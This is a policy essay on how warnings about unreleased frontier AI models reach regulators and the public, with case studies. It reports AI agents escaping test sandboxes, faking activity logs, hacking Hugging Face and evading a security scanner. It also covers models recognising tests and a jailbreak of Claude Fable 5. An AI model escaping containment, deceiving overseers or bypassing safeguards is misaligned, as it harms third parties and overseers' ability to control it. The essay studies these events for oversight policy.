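Ball and Kokotajlo tried to limit how much disclosure helps competitors by asking companies to disclose what a model can do but not the method behind it. Their offer of anonymity helps less, because only a few companies could have made the announcement and the news encourages competitors whichever company it comes from. A better reply is that competitors are the outsiders most likely to know already. They hire each other's staff, hear rumours and can guess from their own results what is possible. A hospital has none of these sources, so secrecy hides more from a hospital than from a competing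 laboratory.

This reply is weaker when applied to the detailed evidence behind an announcement. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November study, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. But the public couldn't check most of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

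Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should show their evidence as well as their verdict. Cotra argues that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so outside scientists should be able to read the evidence and disagree with the evaluators. These scientists have less to gain from fast progress than company employees do, so they might favour stricter standards. Seeing the evidence would also let people tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

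Cotra also regards some help to rivals as a benefit. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately with competitors, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from published material. According to Cotra, their researchers read each other's system cards and risk reports for practical help with monitoring and training, but usually find too little detail. This is a good argument for publishing safety methods, but not techniques that make research faster. When a document contains both, somebody still has to decide what to remove.

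### Helping attackers

A general warning usually helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can start preparing without the model, while attackers still need the model to use it in an attack. This advantage shrinks as the warning becomes more detailed, especially in biology.

Outside assessment adds a different risk because more people hold a company's secrets. METR (2026) reports that attackers targeted it twice in the spring of 2026. In March they stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill. In May they probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

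METR's precautions limit what a single leak could reveal. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. A company could avoid the added risk of a leak by writing its own report, but readers would have less reason to believe it. Anthropic has decided that independence is worth some risk of a leak. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company was giving METR's staff access and letting them publish their results because it could not publish all of the relevant information itself.

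### Publicity

Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing a public-relations move, and many academics had suspected the same of the GPT-2 announcement. A company that says its model is too powerful to sell is telling customers and investors that it is ahead of its competitors, and customers can't try the model to find out whether it falls short.

Companies may also have reasons to understate what their models can do. Anthropic's public estimate of its acceleration in August sounded lower than its private one, and Google DeepMind's October report was more cautious than its chief was in an interview. An impressive figure attracts investors, but it may also alarm regulators or show that the company has crossed one of its own safety thresholds. Readers therefore can't discount every claim by the same amount.

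Several existing practices make selective disclosure harder. Mathematicians can check a proof. Outsiders can use Anthropic's hashes to confirm later that the company hasn't altered its record of a software flaw. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the emphasis in Anthropic's August report would probably not break that rule. METR's reluctance to compare companies deprived the public of useful information, but it also gave the companies little to advertise.

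A fixed timetable would help most by making it harder for companies to choose which results to announce. If a company had to publish results on the same set of tests every three months, including for models it didn't intend to sell, it couldn't report only the good results or wait for a product launch. Outside evaluators would still have to run some of the tests, since the company would otherwise be the only one evaluating its models.

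## What each channel revealed about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. Early warnings about unreleased models are meant for events like this one. By then, SB 53 had been in force for six months and the EU's obligations for developers for almost a year, and METR had examined internal models at OpenAI and three other companies. But the first public account of the attack came from Hugging Face.

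### Who knew what

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), from the technical report OpenAI published the same day, and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Inside OpenAI | Outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
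| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Nothing |
| 5 July | Security staff found that agents had taken over an internal service | The service's maker heard about the flaw a day later |
| 11–13 July | Nobody seems to have noticed the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder |
| 16 July | OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement | The public learned that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose it was |
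| 20 July | Investigators connected the attack to OpenAI's own models | OpenAI told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | The public learned that the models were OpenAI's |
| 26 August | | The public learned about the signs in May and June |

OpenAI had its first useful information more than six weeks before the attack, but it didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. One team had seen the message board in May and responders had found it again in June, but the company's security leaders still didn't know about it when they dealt with the takeover on 5 July. They repaired the service, the tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored its employees' worries about security months before the attack.

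Any rule that makes a company report what it knows would have had the same problem, because a company can't warn a regulator about a danger its leaders haven't recognised. Better monitoring might have achieved more. OpenAI did not run its monitors on these tests, and it later found that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

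Hugging Face reported the attack to the police, and published its account about three days after the attack ended. It didn't know which model was responsible, and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. It did not mention that the attack might have come from an AI company's own test. OpenAI did not yet suspect this either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

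Two days later, an alert about strange activity in OpenAI's network led its staff to a store of stolen credentials, some for Hugging Face. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of these after the break-in. The California Department of Justice has since given a different account in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, OpenAI found out about the attack after Hugging Face did.

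In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Readers could reasonably assume the second model would soon be on sale. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that three days later, people in the industry were still asking how the attack had happened, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. OpenAI did not explain until 28 July that the stronger model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

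### Why SB 53 did not require a report

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why it probably did not. Three of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but the attack hurt nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage.

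The fourth kind has three conditions, all open to dispute. The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. There is now much stronger evidence that they did. METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour at OpenAI's request and, according to Mission Local, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

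The Act also requires that the deception happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test arguably does not fall under this exception, because it was designed to measure hacking ability inside a closed environment, not to make models falsify logs or attack a real company. KQED interpreted the exception too broadly when it reported that the Act expressly excludes this kind of test.

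The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any gain in ability increases the risk somewhat, and that an attack with no injuries and little financial loss is far less severe than a mass-casualty event. By contrast, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts thought OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. In August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents.

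Snow gave his answer 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. An official who had read those reports could defend the opposite conclusion. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the law gets the order wrong, because a company has to know whether an event involved deception and raised catastrophic risk before it must report, when reports are meant to help officials find that out.

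A clearer definition would not have produced a timely warning by itself. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after the company made it public. The 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois will apply from January would have fallen on 23 July, also too late. A report could have come before the attack only if the clock had started with the takeover on 5 July, in which case a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. But that takeover had affected only OpenAI's own systems, and the company's security staff thought they had dealt with it.

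OpenAI's confidential summaries of the risks of internal use might have mentioned the research model, but outsiders can't tell.

### What the European rules could reach

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents may not have covered most of the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty begins when a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model.

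The case is less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI was selling it. Sol's agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, so a duty attached to Sol might cover at least that part of the attack. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with reduced safeguards that no customer could buy. If the duty did apply, the Code of Practice's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches would have expired on 25 July, again after OpenAI's public statement.

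KQED noted that a spokesperson told Bloomberg OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident. Those authorities may have included the AI Office. The Commission's questions became public in October, and it is now preparing formal investigations.

The AI Office may also have had some general information in advance. If OpenAI followed the Code when it released Sol, its Model Report outlined how it expected to develop its models over the next six months. OpenAI had trained the research model to be more persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and both qualities contributed to the attack. An official who read about such plans might have asked how OpenAI would contain the resulting model. But no one would have learned from a sentence about future models that agents were already getting out of their test environment.

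### Warnings that already existed

Britain's AI Security Institute had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and found that models like it were increasingly able to carry out long, multi-step hacking operations. OpenAI cited this evaluation in its first statement and concluded that the ability also worked in the real world. The institute was therefore right about what the model could do, but its test did not measure whether OpenAI's own security would hold.

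Other published work had covered the models' conduct. A few months earlier, according to Arnold and Llerena, METR had found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In April, according to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from an isolated system and send a message. It did, and then found a way to reach the wider internet without being asked. In May, METR concluded that AI companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" but not one that was hard to stop. This proved fairly accurate, since OpenAI's agents operated for days without permission and the company began stopping the tests soon after it understood the alert of 19 July.

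A careful reader of these accounts could have predicted in June that a strong model might cheat on a test by hacking its way out, but not which company's test would fail or that the agents would go to Hugging Face for the answers. General warnings were most useful to the AI companies, which could have checked how well they isolated and monitored their own tests. OpenAI had access to all of this published work and far more information of its own.

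Hugging Face may have benefited a little from such warnings. It wrote that the attack matched an "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. It was already using AI to sort through security alerts, which is how it noticed the intruder, but it did not say whether the forecasts influenced its preparations.

Early access for defenders came too late, because OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity only after the attack. Hugging Face was an obvious candidate because so many AI developers use its platform, and with a strong model in the spring it might have found some of its own weaknesses before the attack. Sol may not have been strong enough, however. Its agents reproduced one of the attacks that the research model had worked out, but that doesn't prove they could have discovered it alone. OpenAI let only a few of its own staff use the research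 model, and it seems unlikely that the company would have lent such an experimental model to partners.

### Why public release would not have helped

Public release could not have warned anyone about the research model, because OpenAI had no plan to release it. The model was also dangerous early in its development. OpenAI began training its new research models in May and June, and the attack started on 11 July. Even if the company had wanted to sell the model, the usual weeks or months of preparation would probably have put the launch after the attack.

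The public had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but ordinary use would seldom have exposed the problem. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Customers were using a much better-behaved version than the one that helped attack Hugging Face. They could learn how well Sol programmed, but very little about how it acted without its safeguards.

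Wide use of Sol plausibly made organisations more aware of what AI agents can do, which is an argument for early release. Releasing models quickly could also leave a company with fewer secret ones, but this does not apply to research prototypes, which a company builds to try out an idea and then discards. A policy that covered only products would miss these prototypes, however quickly the products came out.

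The public learned of this attack because the victim noticed it and was willing to talk about it. Hugging Face has security staff, its own computers, and a business that depends on the trust of AI developers. Many organisations have none of these. For example, after agents hijacked the German website in May, the public didn't hear of a link to OpenAI until September. A victim also knows only part of what happened. Hugging Face could describe what the intruder did, but only OpenAI could identify the models or reveal that its staff had seen signs of trouble in May.

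One company's disclosure may make others more willing to disclose. Within weeks of OpenAI's statement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. SB 53 did not require those reports either. The companies might have come forward anyway, but admitting a problem is easier after a competitor has done so.

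### What investigators got from OpenAI

On the same day that OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis that described the agents' behaviour in detail. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local.

Under the terms of the engagement, they agreed not to examine the questions that would most help a regulator: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how serious its security failures were, and how effectively it investigated and repaired them. Mission Local gives the period they could study as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out late May. The public therefore has an independent account of what the models did, but depends on OpenAI's own account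 of what the company knew.

State prosecutors tried to find out more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Alabama had issued a subpoena in August, and 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. Some of the prosecutors still thought about the danger in terms of products. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI had not released it.

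On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how well it controlled them. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta wants civil penalties and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. None of the reporting channels had made this public. Some of these cases may have been minor, and the number alone doesn't help anyone prepare, but it suggests that the Hugging Face attack was an extreme example of something fairly common. OpenAI also refused, according to the complaint, to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and it answered subpoenas mainly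 with public material and a few dozen redacted communications.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The first claim is largely true, and it strengthens the argument for requiring every lab to report such incidents. A subpoena can force a company to disclose facts it would rather keep private, but prosecutors usually don't know whom to subpoena until there is a public scandal.

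### Proposals to change the rules

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. He wanted them to publish records of what the engineers asked for and what the agents did. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had declined to support until Governor Newsom signed it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the Act to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

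This definition would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It might not have covered the earlier takeover of OpenAI's internal service, or the events of 19 July, when agents gained control of part of the company's own research systems. Reports of such incidents could give officials some notice before an outsider is harmed. Arnold and Llerena propose a wider test, based on how much the government or the public would learn from a report. A company would have to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in a dangerous field, and security failures, even if nobody was harmed.

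Some critics found the request convenient for OpenAI. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider wrote that the company could both advertise how frighteningly capable its unreleased models were and take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of Encode was amused by OpenAI's account of its earlier support for the law but welcomed the proposal. He said it helped to hear from OpenAI that a model could be dangerous before release, because the idea was still new to policymakers.

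OpenAI made the request in the last days of the California legislature's session. The changes do not seem to have passed, since Newsom was still recommending wider incident reporting in November. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that was vetoed, would have covered the attack.

The White House responded with a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the end of September after a meeting with President Trump. Duball describes a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and give the responsible staff enough authority to prevent unauthorised hacking. A board committee at each company is to review reports on these controls.

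This addresses a weakness, since an employee with the authority to stop a test might have done so on 27 June. But the White House announced no way to enforce the plan. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was only a start. As Duball describes it, the plan aims to prevent failures and check the controls, so a company could follow all of it without telling Hugging Face, or any other affected company, that an agent had escaped.

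## Whether tests and reports can find what wide use finds

A company can warn people only about faults that somebody has found. If tests and small trials find most of the important ones, the company can publish the results and keep the model to itself. If serious faults show up only among millions of users, even an honest report will leave them out. Millions of users are likely to come across more faults by chance than a small group of testers would, but testers can also search for faults deliberately.

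### Why small trials miss rare faults

Suppose a model has a fault that appears at random in one session out of 100,000. The chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of the fault in one session. For 1,000 test sessions, this is about 1%. In a million sessions, the fault should appear about ten times, and the chance that it never appears is less than one in 20,000. The table gives the chance of seeing a fault at least once.

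| How often the fault occurs | 1,000 tests | 100,000 sessions | 1 million sessions | 100 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 sessions | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Once in 100,000 sessions | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Once in 10 million sessions | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | over 99.9% |

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size of a test set at hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in wide use answer billions a day.

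A larger trial can close part of this gap. About 300,000 sessions give a 95% chance of catching a one-in-100,000 fault, and 10,000 volunteers could complete them in a month at one session a day. The same volunteers would need more than eight years to have the same chance of catching a one-in-ten-million fault. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had only one conversation a week, that fault would occur about 50 times a week.

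A company can also observe a model across many sessions without releasing it. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions of its own coding agents in five months. In 20 million sessions, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 would appear about 200 times. But these were all coding sessions inside an AI company, so they are weak evidence of how a model would treat a lonely teenager or a patient asking about medicines.

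### Searching for faults

Skilled testers create situations in which a fault is likely, rather than waiting for it to appear by chance. For its July 2026 test, in which a model attacked a real software project, AISI turned off the developer's cyber safeguards. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, models took unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In later simulations, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1 and roughly 80% with an earlier Mythos model. AISI said its setup did not reflect commercial use, so ordinary customers might almost never see this behaviour, but testers who knew how to provoke it needed only a few dozen runs.

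Testers can also get more information from each prompt. A model may answer a dangerous question safely on the first try and unsafely once in the next thousand. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of an unsafe answer to each prompt. Most of the risk often comes from the few worst prompts. One prompt with a 1 in 10 chance of a harmful answer adds about as much risk as 10,000 prompts with a 1 in 100,000 chance each.

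They then measured how the worst probabilities grew as they added prompts, and extended the trend to much larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. This is accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one. But the method depends on real users asking the same kinds of questions as the testers, and the testers must decide in advance what counts as a bad answer.

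Models also often recognise tests. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify various records as coming from tests or real use, and it labelled some traditional tests as tests almost 100% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 was often aware of being tested and did not always mention this in its written reasoning. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, more tests of the same kind will only increase its developer's false confidence that it will behave well in real use.

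### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to make tests resemble real use. They took past conversations between people and an older model, removed the older model's last answer, had the new model write a replacement, and counted the bad answers.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports results from about 1.3 million conversations. Before GPT-5.4's release, the researchers recorded forecasts of how often it would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across this and earlier models, half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate OpenAI later measured among real users, though a few were wrong by a factor of about ten. GPT-5.2 wrongly classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.1% of replayed conversations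 it correctly classified as tests.

The replays would also have revealed, before release, a fault that nobody had been looking for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI found in the ChatGPT conversations it studied.

This is the best evidence that a company can predict what wide use will reveal. Outsiders can do some of this prediction too, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations. OpenAI found that 95% of forecasts based on WildChat were within about a factor of eleven of the real rates. To predict how GPT-5.5 would behave when used internally, the company also replayed 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents, using another model to simulate the tools. A government evaluator could ask for the same test on a model that will never go on sale.

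OpenAI doesn't expect replays to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Replays also depend on people having used an earlier model widely. If a company stopped releasing models for a year or two, its newest model would be tested on questions people had written for a much weaker one, and the replays would miss whatever people try only when a model is good enough to do it.

### GPT-4o's flattery

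The best-known fault to pass a company's review was a common one. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

A thousand ordinary conversations would probably have contained many examples of flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the review did not stop the update. The company had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had no specific test for it before release. The model did well on general tests of behaviour. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's (an A/B test), and that group liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said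 the model "felt" slightly off. The company trusted the users over the experts and later called this the wrong decision.

A larger A/B test would have given the same wrong result more precisely, because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and thought these ratings had probably contributed to the problem. The company needed people who would describe the model's manner, not just rate its answers. Wide use made the problem clear in two days, but a few thousand volunteers might also have revealed it. OpenAI later planned an optional "alpha" stage for users who wanted to give direct feedback before a launch.

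A confidential report to officials would have worked badly in this case, because the test results were mostly good and the best warning was a few experts' unease, which the company had decided to overrule. Public use also showed OpenAI how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which no test of the model could have revealed. OpenAI had not seen as much of this even a year earlier, and testers can't easily prepare for a use they don't know about.

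### A model that works for days

In July 2026, OpenAI reported on the unreleased model that disproved Erdős's conjecture. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox (a closed environment that restricts what a model can do), but this one often kept looking for a way out.

In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. In another task, after a security scanner blocked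 the model, it disguised what it was doing and openly told the user that the disguise was meant to get past the scanner.

Limited use by OpenAI's own staff revealed this behaviour, which its existing tests had not captured. Rare faults are more likely to appear in long tasks because each step is another chance for one to occur. If a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step, it will break one in about 0.1% of ten-step tasks but 39% of 5,000-step tasks. A few dozen employees who give a model long tasks can therefore find faults that would hardly ever appear in short conversations.

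Public use was unnecessary here, and the trial's small scale made it easier to stop. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access.

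This worked because somebody was watching, which was not true of the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Zvi praised the company for pausing the model and for its candour, but objected that it had gone back to using a model that would still break rules to finish a job. He thinks learning from use works if a developer finds and removes the underlying cause, and that fixing one symptom after another is like "sitting on a time bomb". Wider use would not have resolved this objection, because more users would mainly have found more symptoms.

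The account also came late as a warning to others. The public learned about the faults two months after OpenAI announced the model's mathematical success, and several weeks after the model had returned to limited use.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against hacking. Three days later, the US government restricted the model because of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards.

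Anthropic had tested the safeguards extensively before the launch. Some testers attacked Fable itself, while others attacked Claude Opus 4.8, an older public model, after Anthropic had given it very similar safeguards. The system card describes these results, among others:

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per attempt | Completed 5% of the hacking tasks |
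| Public bounty, on Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, or some 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task |
| Private bounty, on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs, mostly on Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt an earlier method | One serious task and several simpler ones |
| AISI, on Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then sometimes several steps of an attack |

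AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It is unclear whether American officials had tried the safeguards, but they knew about the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

After the launch, researchers at Amazon got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how someone could exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, which he did the same day, 11 June. The next evening the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals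 from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the problem when it should have fixed it or paused access. The public evidence suggests the jailbreak was minor, although much of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

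The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials more early access to new models and their safeguards. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), it also agreed to report malicious activity, and the Commerce Department kept the option of restoring the restrictions.

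One skilled team found this weakness within about two days, so Anthropic did not need millions of users to find it. Amazon was already a partner in Project Glasswing, and Anthropic could have asked it to attack the safeguards before the launch. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the government may have asked Amazon for feedback on the model, in which case Amazon's work was partly an official test after release. The number of attempts seems to have mattered less than the testers' methods. People in the bounty programmes could not automate their attacks or go back a step when the safeguards blocked them.

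The episode is awkward for supporters of disclosure because a published warning already existed. The system card described AISI's jailbreak, which sounds at least as serious as Amazon's, yet no official seems to have acted on it. When a chief executive told a cabinet member about a similar finding, an order followed within about a day. Officials had no agreed way to judge either finding. Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, which Anthropic explains in a post on Fable's safeguards. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover. Busy officials could use a system card more easily if it gave these scores.

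### What a restricted version reveals

The weakness in Fable's safeguards mattered because the public could use the model. If Anthropic had kept Fable for its own staff, outsiders would have wanted to know what the model could do, and the evidence from Fable on that question is uneven.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and they score about the same wherever Fable's safeguards don't intervene. Someone who uses Fable to write software or solve mathematical problems therefore learns a lot about Mythos. But when the safeguards detect a request about hacking, certain kinds of biology or frontier AI development, most of Anthropic's products pass it to Opus 4.8.

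Anthropic asked its models to write working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. On another hacking benchmark, Fable's safeguards intervened in 407 of 410 attempts, so a customer who used Fable to judge the internal model's hacking ability would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8.

Hacking, biology and AI research are also the subjects on which governments and defenders most want early warning. The public could learn more about these from the system card than from using the product. AISI had also tested an early version of Mythos 5, so readers did not have to rely entirely on Anthropic's own figures. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and AISI judged that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside.

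As a company's safeguards improve, people will learn less about these abilities by using its public models. People will depend more on evaluators who can test the version without safeguards, even if the company releases every model it trains.

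## Whether people prepare for a model they cannot use

Even if evaluators measure an unreleased model's abilities correctly and the company publishes their results, somebody still has to change a law, a budget or a maintenance schedule in response. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is the best test so far of whether people do this, because almost nobody who heard about the model could use it. Officials in Washington reacted within days, but reactions among ordinary companies or the public are much harder to find.

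### Governments

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it was in a bitter dispute with the Trump administration. Talks about how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's AI in classified settings had broken down, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that the White House at one point considered an order to remove Anthropic from government systems entirely. But ten days after the announcement, the White House met Anthropic's chief executive and called the talks productive. The White House now wanted wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

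Officials asked Anthropic to hold off on offering the model to more operators of critical digital infrastructure, according to a Wall Street Journal report that SarkariForms reposted, and put the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in charge of the response. Trump signed his order on early access on 2 June. He had scrapped a version with a 90-day review on 21 May, after technology executives and some of his advisers objected to its length. On his first day in office in 2025, Trump had cancelled a Biden-era rule that made companies give the government their safety test results. CIO Dive attributes the administration's change of course to Mythos.

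The new order came eight weeks after the announcement. President Biden's order, which contained the rule that Trump cancelled, came eleven months after the public launch of ChatGPT. The comparison isn't quite fair, because officials knew much more about AI by 2026, but it shows that a government can respond quickly to a model the public can't use.

Mythos did not cause everything that Washington did that spring.

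| Date | US measure | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | Testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Partnerships that already existed, perhaps with new urgency |
| 2 June | Order on early access and software flaws | Mainly the Mythos announcement |
| 5 June | Directive to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
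| 12 June | Restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, a public model |

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the explanation for the 5 June directive to policy experts. The strictest of the four measures followed a public release, so this history also offers some support for the case for release.

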